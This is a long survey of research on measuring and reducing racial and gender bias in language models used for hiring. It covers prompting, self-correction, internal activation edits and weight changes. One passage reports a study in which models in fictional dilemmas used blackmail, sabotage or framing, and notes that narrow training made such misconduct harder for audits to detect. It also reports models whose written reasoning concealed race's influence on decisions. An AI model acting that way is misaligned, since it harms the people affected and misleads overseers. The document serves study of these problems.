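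The overall changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant, but the Llama result is weak evidence about reasoning. Llama has no reasoning mode, so the researchers added "let's think step by step" to a prompt that also forbade any text beyond the word pairs, which left the model no room to write out its steps. The OpenAI comparison is also imperfect because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models and may differ in more than reasoning. The cleanest comparisons are for Claude and Gemini, because each is a single model with reasoning switched on or off. Claude's score fell sharply, and Gemini's barely changed.

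The effect also depended on the topic. Scores for skin tone stayed close to 1 in every family. Apsel and Jones suggest this may be because "light" and "dark" have strong positive and negative meanings unrelated to people. Bias against old people rose from 0.467 to 0.752 in OpenAI's models and hardly changed in Claude. In Gemini, which otherwise barely responded, it fell from 0.868 to 0.104.

The average score for weight also looked stable, but only because the models moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's models went from −0.219 to 0.189, while Claude went from −0.131 to −0.719, so it now mostly paired "fat" with pleasant words and "thin" with unpleasant ones. A reversed stereotype like this lowers Claude's average across topics because it cancels out an ordinary one. If we ignore the direction of each topic's bias, that average fell from 0.61 to 0.32, which is still a large improvement but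 smaller than the one in the table.

To test whether reasoning weakens word associations in general, Apsel and Jones repeated the experiment with words such as "cause" and "restore". People rate these words as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near bad things and "restore" near good ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model family. Apsel and Jones therefore think that reasoning may bring in values that providers trained into their models, which would help explain why the families differ. If so, reasoning may help only when the model recognizes that a task involves prejudice, and subtler cues such as dialect could still affect its decisions.

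Apsel and Jones also warn that a lower score on their test may not mean less bias elsewhere. The test has the model sort words, which is very different from choosing whom to interview. The hiring experiments of Karvonen and Marks are closer to the employer's problem, and in them the benefit of reasoning disappeared under a stricter acceptance rule.

### When a model corrects itself

Asking a model to review its own answer can make the answer worse. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four open models six tests of bias and two of general ability (science questions and arithmetic), then had each model review and revise its answers. All four scored lower on average after the review. Llama-3.1-8B fell 9.5 points, from 52.3 to 42.8, and Qwen3-8B fell 13.5.

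Llama's losses were not limited to the bias tests. Its arithmetic score fell from 81.8 to 67.2, though its score on one bias test rose from 33.5 to 57.8. A lower score on a bias test does not necessarily mean more prejudice, since a model also loses points when it abandons a correct answer. These models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the far larger ones that providers sell through APIs.

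Another experiment suggests why correction is difficult. Feng and colleagues forced the models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as the claim that a chief executive must be dominant, so a male candidate fits better. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the models then wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", which can signal second thoughts. Even then, they usually defended the stereotype. A language model picks each word to fit the preceding text, which here included a biased premise.

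The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to correct itself. They started from 10,000 questions in BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. For each question, they obtained a fair answer from the larger model GPT-4o and used Qwen's own answer from before this training as the biased example. Qwen learned to produce the fair answer both when it was given only the question and when it was also given the biased answer and an instruction to correct it.

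Next came preference training on pairs of answers that shared their opening steps. Only the continuations counted, so training did not penalize the sound reasoning that came before a biased step. Feng and colleagues also wanted to prevent easy examples from accounting for all the progress. For a batch of B pairs with margins m₁ to m_B, they rewarded a high value of

J = (Σ mᵢ)² / (B × Σ mᵢ²)

Four pairs with margins of 1 give J = 1. If one pair has a margin of 4 and the other three have margins of 0, the total is the same but J is 1/4. In a final stage, Qwen generated its own training pairs from 5,000 questions without answers. The researchers kept a revised answer only if the last three versions reached the same conclusion.

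Without self-correction, Qwen's average score rose from 77.5 before training to 81.7 after it. With self-correction, the trained model averaged 82.1. A control model that learned from the same fair answers but never practiced correcting biased ones fell from 78.3 to 44.2 when the researchers told it to correct itself. At the same stage of training, the model that had practiced went from 80.6 to 80.9. Practice therefore prevented the drop, but self-correction never added more than half a point.

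The rise from 77.5 to 81.7 also overstates the progress on bias. More than a quarter of the rise comes from the science questions, on which Qwen's score went from 83.7 to 93.1. More direct evidence comes from 1,000 BBQ questions that Qwen answered normally, without a forced stereotype. Its errors fell from 89 to 26, and those with stereotyped reasoning fell from about 26 to 6. The training questions also came from BBQ, so this improvement is on the kind of question Qwen was trained on.

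Feng and colleagues report similar gains for a trained version of Llama, but its scores are almost identical to the trained Qwen's on many tests. That would be a strange coincidence for two different models, so the Qwen results are the safer evidence.

### Why prompts often leave the pattern in place

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied how much of a model's bias remains when a prompt gives it a task. They gave four open models 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and had the models decide which occupation the pronoun refers to. If a model picks "carpenter" in 80% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", its bias for carpenters is 30 percentage points.

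They measured this for 40 occupations before and after prompting. Before prompting, they used the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations as continuations of the text. After prompting, they used its answers to a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of biases, and used a separate question-answering benchmark to do the same for other attributes.

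| Attribute | Lowest correlation reported |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

For gender, the correlation was at least 0.97 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, in similar proportions, but the bias may still be smaller than before. If a prompt halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with an ordinary task prompt, while the correlation was 0.94. The correlations show that the pattern persists, but Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the earlier bias causes the later one.

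The bias was also much larger when grammar left the answer open. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 48.7% on ambiguous sentences and 7.3% on sentences with only one correct reading. If hiring decisions follow the same pattern, bias will matter most for candidates whose qualifications do not clearly determine whether they should be hired.

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried several prompts designed to reduce bias. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B:

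| Strategy | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Anti-bias instruction | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Have the model explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Have the model answer again without bias | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Use neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| State the opposite of the stereotype for most people in each occupation | 9.3% | −0.47 |

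The plain instruction barely reduced the bias, and the two methods that prompted the model to examine or revise its answer slightly increased it. Neutral placeholders worked well on this model, but the correlation stayed at 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon 40B and 0.95 in Mistral 7B.

The opposite-stereotype prompts state, for example, that most drummers are women. They produced negative correlations, meaning that occupations that had leaned male now tended to lean female. A stronger version, with "all" instead of "most", gave a correlation of −0.80 in Llama 3 70B but 0.87 in Falcon, which kept most of its original pattern. The method would be of little use to an employer because it relies on false statements and can reverse a bias.

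No strategy worked everywhere, and Sivakumar and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs good reasoning skills to benefit from such prompts. Falcon, which responded poorly, had the lowest score of the four on a general reasoning benchmark. But the placeholders worked better on Llama 3 8B than on the more capable 70B version, so reasoning ability cannot be the whole explanation. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers also found that the models' attention heads, which determine which parts of the text the model draws on at each step, behaved much the same before and after prompting. The prompts may therefore change the input without much changing how the model processes it.

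Even general training can leave the pattern of bias intact. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral 7B before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1%, but the correlation between the two versions' biases was 0.99.

### Does trained behavior generalize?

Training aimed at a specific fault can change behavior much more, but the change may not extend far beyond the training examples. Three Anthropic publications are relevant, although none is a study of social bias.

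In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these examples, which included good reasons as well as good behavior, reduced the rate to about 3%. A deployer with a fine-tuning service could try the same method with an anti-bias instruction, to train the instruction's effect into the model's weights.

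Training the model on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the remaining misconduct harder to detect. An employer would run the same risk if it fine-tuned a model on pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name and then tested it on similar pairs. The model could pass and still treat graduates of historically Black colleges differently.

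The researchers got better results from training conversations that looked less like the test. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. About 3 million tokens of them worked as well on the test as roughly 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behavior, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

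Other targeted training has carried over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These faults already had good public benchmarks, so the agents could optimize for several benchmarks at once.

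Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects a model's written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to its decisions. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An employer that reads the model's reasoning for each rejection might therefore find no sign of prejudice even if race influenced the decision. For similar reasons, Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activations.

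## The case for editing the model's internals

Anti-bias instructions and training try to stop a model from using an applicant's race in its decision, but the model can still infer race. Editing the internals aims to remove that inference. If the calculation behind the "yes" or "no" contains no usable information about race, no wording of the job description or résumé can make race matter, and the employer doesn't have to anticipate every prompt. Karvonen and Marks make a similar argument. There are too many combinations of jobs, companies and candidates to test every prompt, but a model tends to encode a concept such as race similarly across many prompts, so a single edit may cover them all.

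Deleting names from résumés has the same aim but leaves other clues to race, such as the applicant's college. An internal edit acts after the model has combined these clues. If different clues lead to the same internal signal, the edit can remove that signal without anyone having to list the clues. The edit also applies one formula to every applicant, so the employer doesn't have to set separate cut-offs for each racial group or ask new applicants for their race.

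### Subtracting a gender direction

The approach began with word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Simple arithmetic on such vectors can complete analogies, because the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title. The researchers generated 150 analogies from "she" and "he" and showed each to ten crowd workers. For 29 of the analogies, at least five workers saw a gender stereotype.

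To find where the embedding stored gender, the researchers took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" and subtracted one vector from the other. Most of the variation among the ten differences lay along one direction. They called it g, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from every word that ought to be neutral:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Here w·g is the word's position along the gender direction, and the division restores the vector's length to 1. A further step, called equalizing, places the two words of each gendered pair at the same distance from every neutral word.

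Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, and the first represents gender. "Nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), "she" at (0.8, 0.6) and "he" at (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives "nurse" a similarity of 0.96 to "she" and 0.28 to "he". Neutralizing moves "nurse" to (0, 1). Equalizing gives both pronouns the average of their second coordinates, 0.7, and changes their first coordinates to about 0.71 for "she" and −0.71 for "he". "Nurse" then has a similarity of 0.7 to each pronoun.

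The method can also weaken associations between neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. But equalizing erases some legitimate distinctions, such as the fact that English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offered a gentler version that preserves more of the original embedding.

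### Removing one direction after another

A few hand-picked word pairs may not capture everything an embedding encodes about gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded to a 2019 critique that earlier repairs only covered up the bias. They trained classifiers to find the gender directions instead of choosing them by hand.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of a vector x by a weight and adds the results, giving the score w·x. The researchers trained one to predict gender, then removed the part of every vector that it had used:

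x′ = x − ((w·x) / (w·w)) w

Every edited vector now scores 0, so that classifier can no longer detect gender. The vectors that score 0 form the classifier's null space, so the method is called iterative null-space projection. It is iterative because a new classifier can often detect gender along another direction, so the researchers trained a second classifier on the edited vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated the process.

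Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 words each that leaned male, leaned female or were neutral. Before the edit, a linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of editing, its accuracy was 49.3%. But a small neural network, which can combine coordinates in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The researchers expected this because they had set out to hide gender only from linear classifiers.

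Linear protection is useful because the last layer of many classification networks is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest freezing the rest of the network, projecting the vectors that enter the last layer, and retraining that layer on the edited vectors. The retraining recovers some of the accuracy lost in the edit. The argument is weaker for an edit deep inside a language model, because later layers can perform the kind of nonlinear calculation that recovered gender from the word vectors.

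Thirty-five rounds may also remove more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the relationships between other words less. The longer procedure still did better on a standard test of biased word associations.

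### Erasure in one step

*LEACE* (2023) showed that a formula could replace the repeated training. The method makes the average vector the same in both groups. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on that group's average vector. When the averages are equal, the classifier cannot achieve a lower expected loss, under the standard convex losses used in training, than one that ignores the vector and always predicts the groups' overall shares.

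*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the edit as

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall average μ, then uses the covariance matrix Σ to rescale the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance (with a pseudo-inverse if Σ has no inverse). P then keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that lies along the directions in which the group averages differ. With two groups, there is at most one such direction. The last step returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from x. Among edits that remove the difference between group averages using a linear transformation and a fixed shift, this one changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change.

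The developer needs group labels to fit this formula but not to apply it. *LEACE* also derives an even smaller edit for cases where the label is available for every new input. If two groups of equal size have averages of 3 and 1 on a coordinate, that version subtracts 1 from every value in the first group and adds 1 to every value in the second. Both averages become 2, and the differences within each group do not change.

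A linear score can still help distinguish two groups whose averages are equal. Suppose 90% of group A have a value of 1 on some coordinate and the other 10% have −9, while everyone in group B has 0. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds. Yet a random member of A outranks a random member of B 90% of the time, and if the groups are the same size, a cut-off at 0.5 would classify 95% of people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that the guarantee covers the training loss but not rankings.

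Information can also reappear within a subgroup. A coordinate might average 1 for female nurses and −1 for male nurses, but −1 for female engineers and 1 for male engineers. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average 0 overall, but anyone who knows the profession can use the coordinate to predict gender. This matters for equalized odds, which compares applicants separately among the qualified and the unqualified. Ravfogel and colleagues had encountered the same problem, and in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

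### Moving the signal to a midpoint

Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called an activation, for every token. Removing a direction from an activation sets its position along that direction to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. Affine concept editing, the method Karvonen and Marks used, instead moves the position to the midpoint between the two groups.

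They first ran the model on artificial decision prompts from the earlier study by Tamkin and colleagues and averaged its activations for each group. They took the difference between the averages, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u. With m₁ and m₂ as the two groups' average activations, the edit of an activation v is

b = (m₁·u + m₂·u) / 2

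v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They applied the edit to every token in every layer, once with a direction for race and once with a direction for gender.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u points along the first, and the group averages have first coordinates of 3 and 1, so the midpoint b is 2. An activation of (2.8, 0.5) is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 0.8 from its first coordinate and leaves (2, 0.5). Removing the component along u completely would have given (0, 0.5), whose first coordinate is outside the range between the group averages.

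Everyone now has a 2 in the first coordinate, but the second is unchanged. If it averages 0.6 in one group and 0.2 in the other, even a linear probe can still use it to help tell the groups apart. This can happen with the edit that Karvonen and Marks used, because dividing by the standard deviations can turn u away from the line between the two averages. The second coordinate can also reveal the group when the averages are equal. If half of one group have 0.5 and half have −0.5, while everyone in the other group has 0, a person at (2, 0.5) must belong to the first group. A later layer could detect this from the second coordinate's distance from zero.

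### The hiring experiments

Experiments can test whether such leftovers affect decisions. Karvonen and Marks took up to 120 real résumés of information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns to signal that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight ones, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in some tests.

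Every hiring prompt contained one of the four anti-bias instructions. Two were the short legal reminder and the long statement of fairness principles. The third warned of legal consequences and forbade discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. The fourth told the model to check for hidden assumptions, including job requirements that might exclude some groups without good reason.

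The company descriptions that brought bias back despite these instructions came from the careers pages of Meta, General Motors and Palantir. The resulting gaps, averaged over the four instructions, reached 12 points and favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected of causing the bias.

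The best instruction for one model could be the worst for another, so an employer could not have chosen a wording for one model by testing it on another. With the Meta description, the short legal reminder left a racial gap of 1.3 points in GPT-4o and 11.3 points in Claude Sonnet 4.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the demographic cues changed, and none of its reasoning acknowledged those cues. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing transferable technical skills from military work, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

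The next table shows the racial gap in the open-weight models with the Meta description, before and after editing. The gap is in percentage points, positive when it favors Black candidates and negative when it favors White candidates. "Largest" means the largest gap under any single instruction.

| Model | Average before | Largest before | Average after | Largest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
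| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 12.6 | 0.2 | −2.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 14.9 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

The averages after editing look better than the individual results because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Even so, the improvement is large for the two models with the worst bias. It also held in a harder test that combined the General Motors description with the instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Racial gaps in that test reached 9.5 points before the edit and at most 1.8 after it. Gender gaps were smaller before the edit, which did not shrink all of them. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favor of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Each group had only about 220 decisions, so the increase is about four decisions.

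The college test provides stronger support for editing internals. The résumés without names listed an alumni technology network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one (Georgetown University or Emory University). Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. The researchers then applied the edit they had fitted on artificial prompts, which contained none of these college cues. After the edit, both models favored candidates from the mostly White colleges, Mistral by 1.0 point and Gemma by 2.1.

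College affiliation can suggest prestige or region as well as race, though the researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The edit was designed for race, so its success suggests that race accounted for much of the original gap. It also supports the central argument for internal edits, because a repair fitted to one kind of cue worked on another. Karvonen and Marks cite less successful work by Nguyen and Tan (2025), who erased a race-related subspace from two smaller models. Bias fell by about half, and the repair generalized poorly to prompts with a different format.

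### What the edit costs

Karvonen and Marks measured the damage to general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The edit lowered scores by 0.10 points in Mistral, 0.48 in Gemma-2, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. An early version of the edit, which set the directions to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers suspect that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

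General test scores can miss changes in how a model performs the employer's actual task. With the simple hiring prompt, the edit changed each model's overall interview rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. With the Meta description, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks interpret these shifts mainly as the correction of bias, but closing a gap cannot explain all of Gemma's change. With the legal reminder, Gemma had selected 43% of White candidates and 56% of Black candidates for interviews. After the edit, it selected 72% and 73%, both far above the original 56%. The edit made the model fairer between the races but also much less selective. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for that and test the model again.

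All these results come from open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks showed that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were biased but could not edit those models, because the edit has to run inside the model at every layer. The employer in our example could therefore use the edit only by switching to an open-weight model or persuading the provider to apply it. The employer would also need evidence from its own setting, since the experiments covered two races, two genders and one field of work, and generally lacked detailed job descriptions.

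### Changing the weights

The edits above alter activations each time the model runs. A developer can instead change the weights once, and the simplest way is to retrain only the last layer. Consider the chest X-ray networks that could recognize the hospital. By the last layer, a network may have one feature that reflects signs of pneumonia and another that reflects the hospital:

score = a × (signs of pneumonia) + c × (hospital)

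Ordinary training can make c large if pneumonia is much more common in one hospital. The developer can freeze everything before this layer and retrain a and c on a set of scans in which pneumonia is equally common in both hospitals. In this set, the hospital doesn't help predict the disease, so a large c no longer reduces the training error. This needs far less computation than retraining the whole network, and the balanced set can be much smaller than the original data.

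The repair works only if the earlier layers kept the useful feature. If they encode only the hospital, no choice of a and c can recover the signs of pneumonia. The repair also leaves the misleading feature in place, which is why Orgad and colleagues could reduce the measured gender bias of their occupation classifier without changing the language model's internals.

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, considered changes to the whole network. They define "intra-processing" as using a new dataset to adjust a trained model's weights so that the model is fairer on the new task. They gave each adjusted model a score equal to its accuracy if its bias was below 0.05, and zero otherwise.

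Their simplest method multiplies every weight by a random number, usually close to 1, and keeps the best of many attempts. Another uses an optimization algorithm to search for better weights one layer at a time. Their most elaborate method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the model's bias on small batches of data. Ordinary training cannot use group fairness measures directly, because they count decisions and so do not change smoothly with the weights, but it can use the critic's smooth estimate. While the estimated bias is too high, the method multiplies the model's prediction error by a penalty, so training pushes the weights toward lower bias as well as higher accuracy.

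The researchers compared these methods with three post-processing methods on records about income, reoffending and bank marketing, and on celebrity photographs. The weight changes performed significantly better overall, and the critic was most useful for photographs. But the comparison favored the weight-changing methods, because they optimized the score the researchers used to judge the results, whereas each post-processing method minimized its own fairness measure and ignored the permitted margin of 0.05. Cruz and Hardt later criticized earlier comparisons for a similar imbalance.

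The same study found that when a network was trained from ten random starting points, its bias scores varied about ten times as much as its accuracy. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in fairness, and some are harder to repair because more of their calculation relies on the protected attribute.

### Unlearning stereotypes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, changed weights in language models by training them to make stereotyped text less likely. For each stereotyped continuation, let p be the probability that the model gives it and p_ref the probability from a frozen copy of the original. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the forgetting loss is the average of

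−(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(p / p_ref))

With β = 0.1, halving the probability of a stereotype lowers this loss from 13.9 to 13.2. The formula resembles the loss in direct preference optimization, but it includes only the probability of the bad answer.

Forgetting alone would damage the model, so Liu and colleagues added two more losses. The first trains the model to produce sentences that contradict the stereotypes, and the second penalizes it for changing its predictions on unrelated text. Without the first loss, one model's score for coherent language fell by 35 points. They also mixed a few contradicting sentences into the material to be forgotten, and swapped the two sets whenever the model began to prefer the opposite of a stereotype.

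They trained and tested the models on separate parts of StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. Its stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to the one contradicting the stereotype, so 50 is ideal.

| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language score |
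|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.7 | 50.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3 | 50.6 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.2 | 49.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

Scores also moved closer to 50 on a second benchmark that the researchers had not used for training. But a score of 50 does not mean the model is neutral on every sentence, because a model that strongly preferred the stereotype in half the sentences and strongly rejected it in the other half would also score 50.

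Liu and colleagues then took the weight changes they had learned on the base version of Llama 3 8B and added them to the version trained to follow instructions. Its stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8. The same procedure lowered Mistral's score from 65.2 to 53.6. This suggests that the two versions of each model share much of their bias, which fits Sivakumar and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning leaves the pattern of bias almost unchanged.

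The researchers also predict that models built on an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased. The transfer test does not establish this, because they added the repair after instruction training. A better test would be to repair the base model first, then train it on ordinary instructions and check whether the bias returns.

More recent methods change only a small part of the model. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the inputs to the final layer that contribute most to stereotyped predictions and fixes them at a constant value. *I Can Debias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the parts of a model that help it avoid stereotypes. It compares the model's activations on questions answered with and without a stereotype, and selects less than 2% of the parameters. Switching these off in Mistral 7B reduced accuracy from 70.9% to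 4.7% on questions where the right response was that the text did not give the answer. Switching off a similar random selection reduced it only to 63.0%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the selected parameters and report better fairness with little loss of general ability. This approach has an advantage over erasure, which might remove an awareness of race that the model could use to correct itself. However, the drop in accuracy does not prove that the selected parameters are specific to prejudice, since a model that had lost the general ability to respond "can't answer" would fail the same questions. Parameters selected for one social category also affected all the others, sometimes more strongly than the one used to select them.

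### Attributes that spread and overlap

A small, precise edit depends on the attribute occupying a small, separate part of the representation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested this in CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space of 512 coordinates. They examined an existing repair that finds the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting an attribute and replaces their values with neutral ones. On photographs of faces, a linear probe predicted gender with 94.7% accuracy before the repair and 94.0% after. For race and age, accuracy also fell by less than one percentage point.

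A direction can run across all 512 coordinates, so replacing some of them leaves much of it intact. Zhao and colleagues used iterative null-space projection to remove whole directions. The probe's accuracy was still 92.9% after they removed one gender direction, but fell to 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten. Guessing would give 50%. Karvonen and Marks moved activations along only one direction per attribute in each layer, so a probe may well still be able to detect race in their edited models. They measured hiring decisions, which can become fairer even if the attribute remains.

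More thorough removal can affect other attributes. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten race directions, the gender probe's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 68.3%. Removing ten age directions lowered it to 55.5%, but removing ten gender directions hardly changed the accuracy of the race and age probes. This overlap may be harmless when all three attributes are protected, but an edit could also remove useful information. For example, removing everything that predicts age could remove part of what the model encodes about work experience.

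Overlap can also make other biases worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four repairs on ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two repairs subtracted a bias direction from the activations, one near the end of the model and the other in its last five layers. The third, BiasEdit, used small additional networks to calculate changes to the weights, and the fourth was an anti-bias prompt. The researchers aimed each repair at race, religion, gender and profession in turn and measured its effect on all four, for a total of 160 experiments and 640 measurements.

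BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 45% for the prompt, 42.5% for subtraction in five layers, and 35% for subtraction in one layer. The study counted any decrease as a success, although a score that falls below 50 can mean the stereotype has reversed.

On a combined measure of bias and language ability, only 20.6% of the experiments brought a significant improvement in the category they targeted. In the other categories, 31.5% of the measurements became significantly worse. That second figure does not mean that bias increased in nearly a third of cases, because of how the measure works:

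combined score = language score × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score (S) of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If a repair lowers the language score to 80 and leaves the stereotype score at 60, the combined score falls to 64, even though the model prefers stereotypes as often as before. Chand and colleagues also plotted stereotype scores separately, and many repairs that reduced the targeted stereotypes increased others. Some of the largest side effects were in religion, but the benchmark had only 78 examples for it, so a change in one answer moved the score by 1.3 points.

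These results are less favorable to internal edits than those of Karvonen and Marks, possibly because Chand and colleagues used smaller models, which generally lost more language ability after the repairs, and because their subtraction set the bias direction to zero instead of a midpoint. But Karvonen and Marks measured only race and gender, so their edit could have changed how the models treated older or disabled applicants without affecting the reported results. An employer that edits an open-weight model would need matched-pair tests for age and disability too, before and after the edit.

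## Whether bias left inside the model matters

A probe could probably still detect race in the models that Karvonen and Marks edited, yet those models made fairer hiring decisions. Researchers disagree about whether such leftover information is a problem. Some think it becomes dangerous when someone puts the model to a new use, because a later classifier can learn to use whatever a probe can detect. Others consider it harmless, since a model also encodes the length of a résumé and nobody objects unless length starts to affect who gets an interview.

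### Gender among a word's neighbors

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two word embeddings that other researchers had already debiased. One was the Google News embedding from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a gender direction. The other, GN-GloVe, was trained to push gender into the last coordinate of each vector so that users could drop that coordinate. Both methods defined a word's bias as its position along the line from "she" to "he", and both worked by that definition.

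The objection is that most neutral words keep their old neighbors. After the repair, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Suppose each word's vector has three coordinates and the first is the gender direction. "Nurse" is at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.64, −0.48) and "captain" at (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48). Setting the first coordinate to zero and rescaling each vector to its original length gives (0, 0.8, 0.6), (0, 0.8, −0.6) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). The similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" falls from 0.54 to 0.28, but the second coordinate still separates both from "captain".

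To test this on real embeddings, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in each original embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They used an algorithm to sort the repaired vectors for these words into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Guessing would be right half the time in either test.

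| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the words' original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the leaning of new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its share of male-leaning neighbors | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

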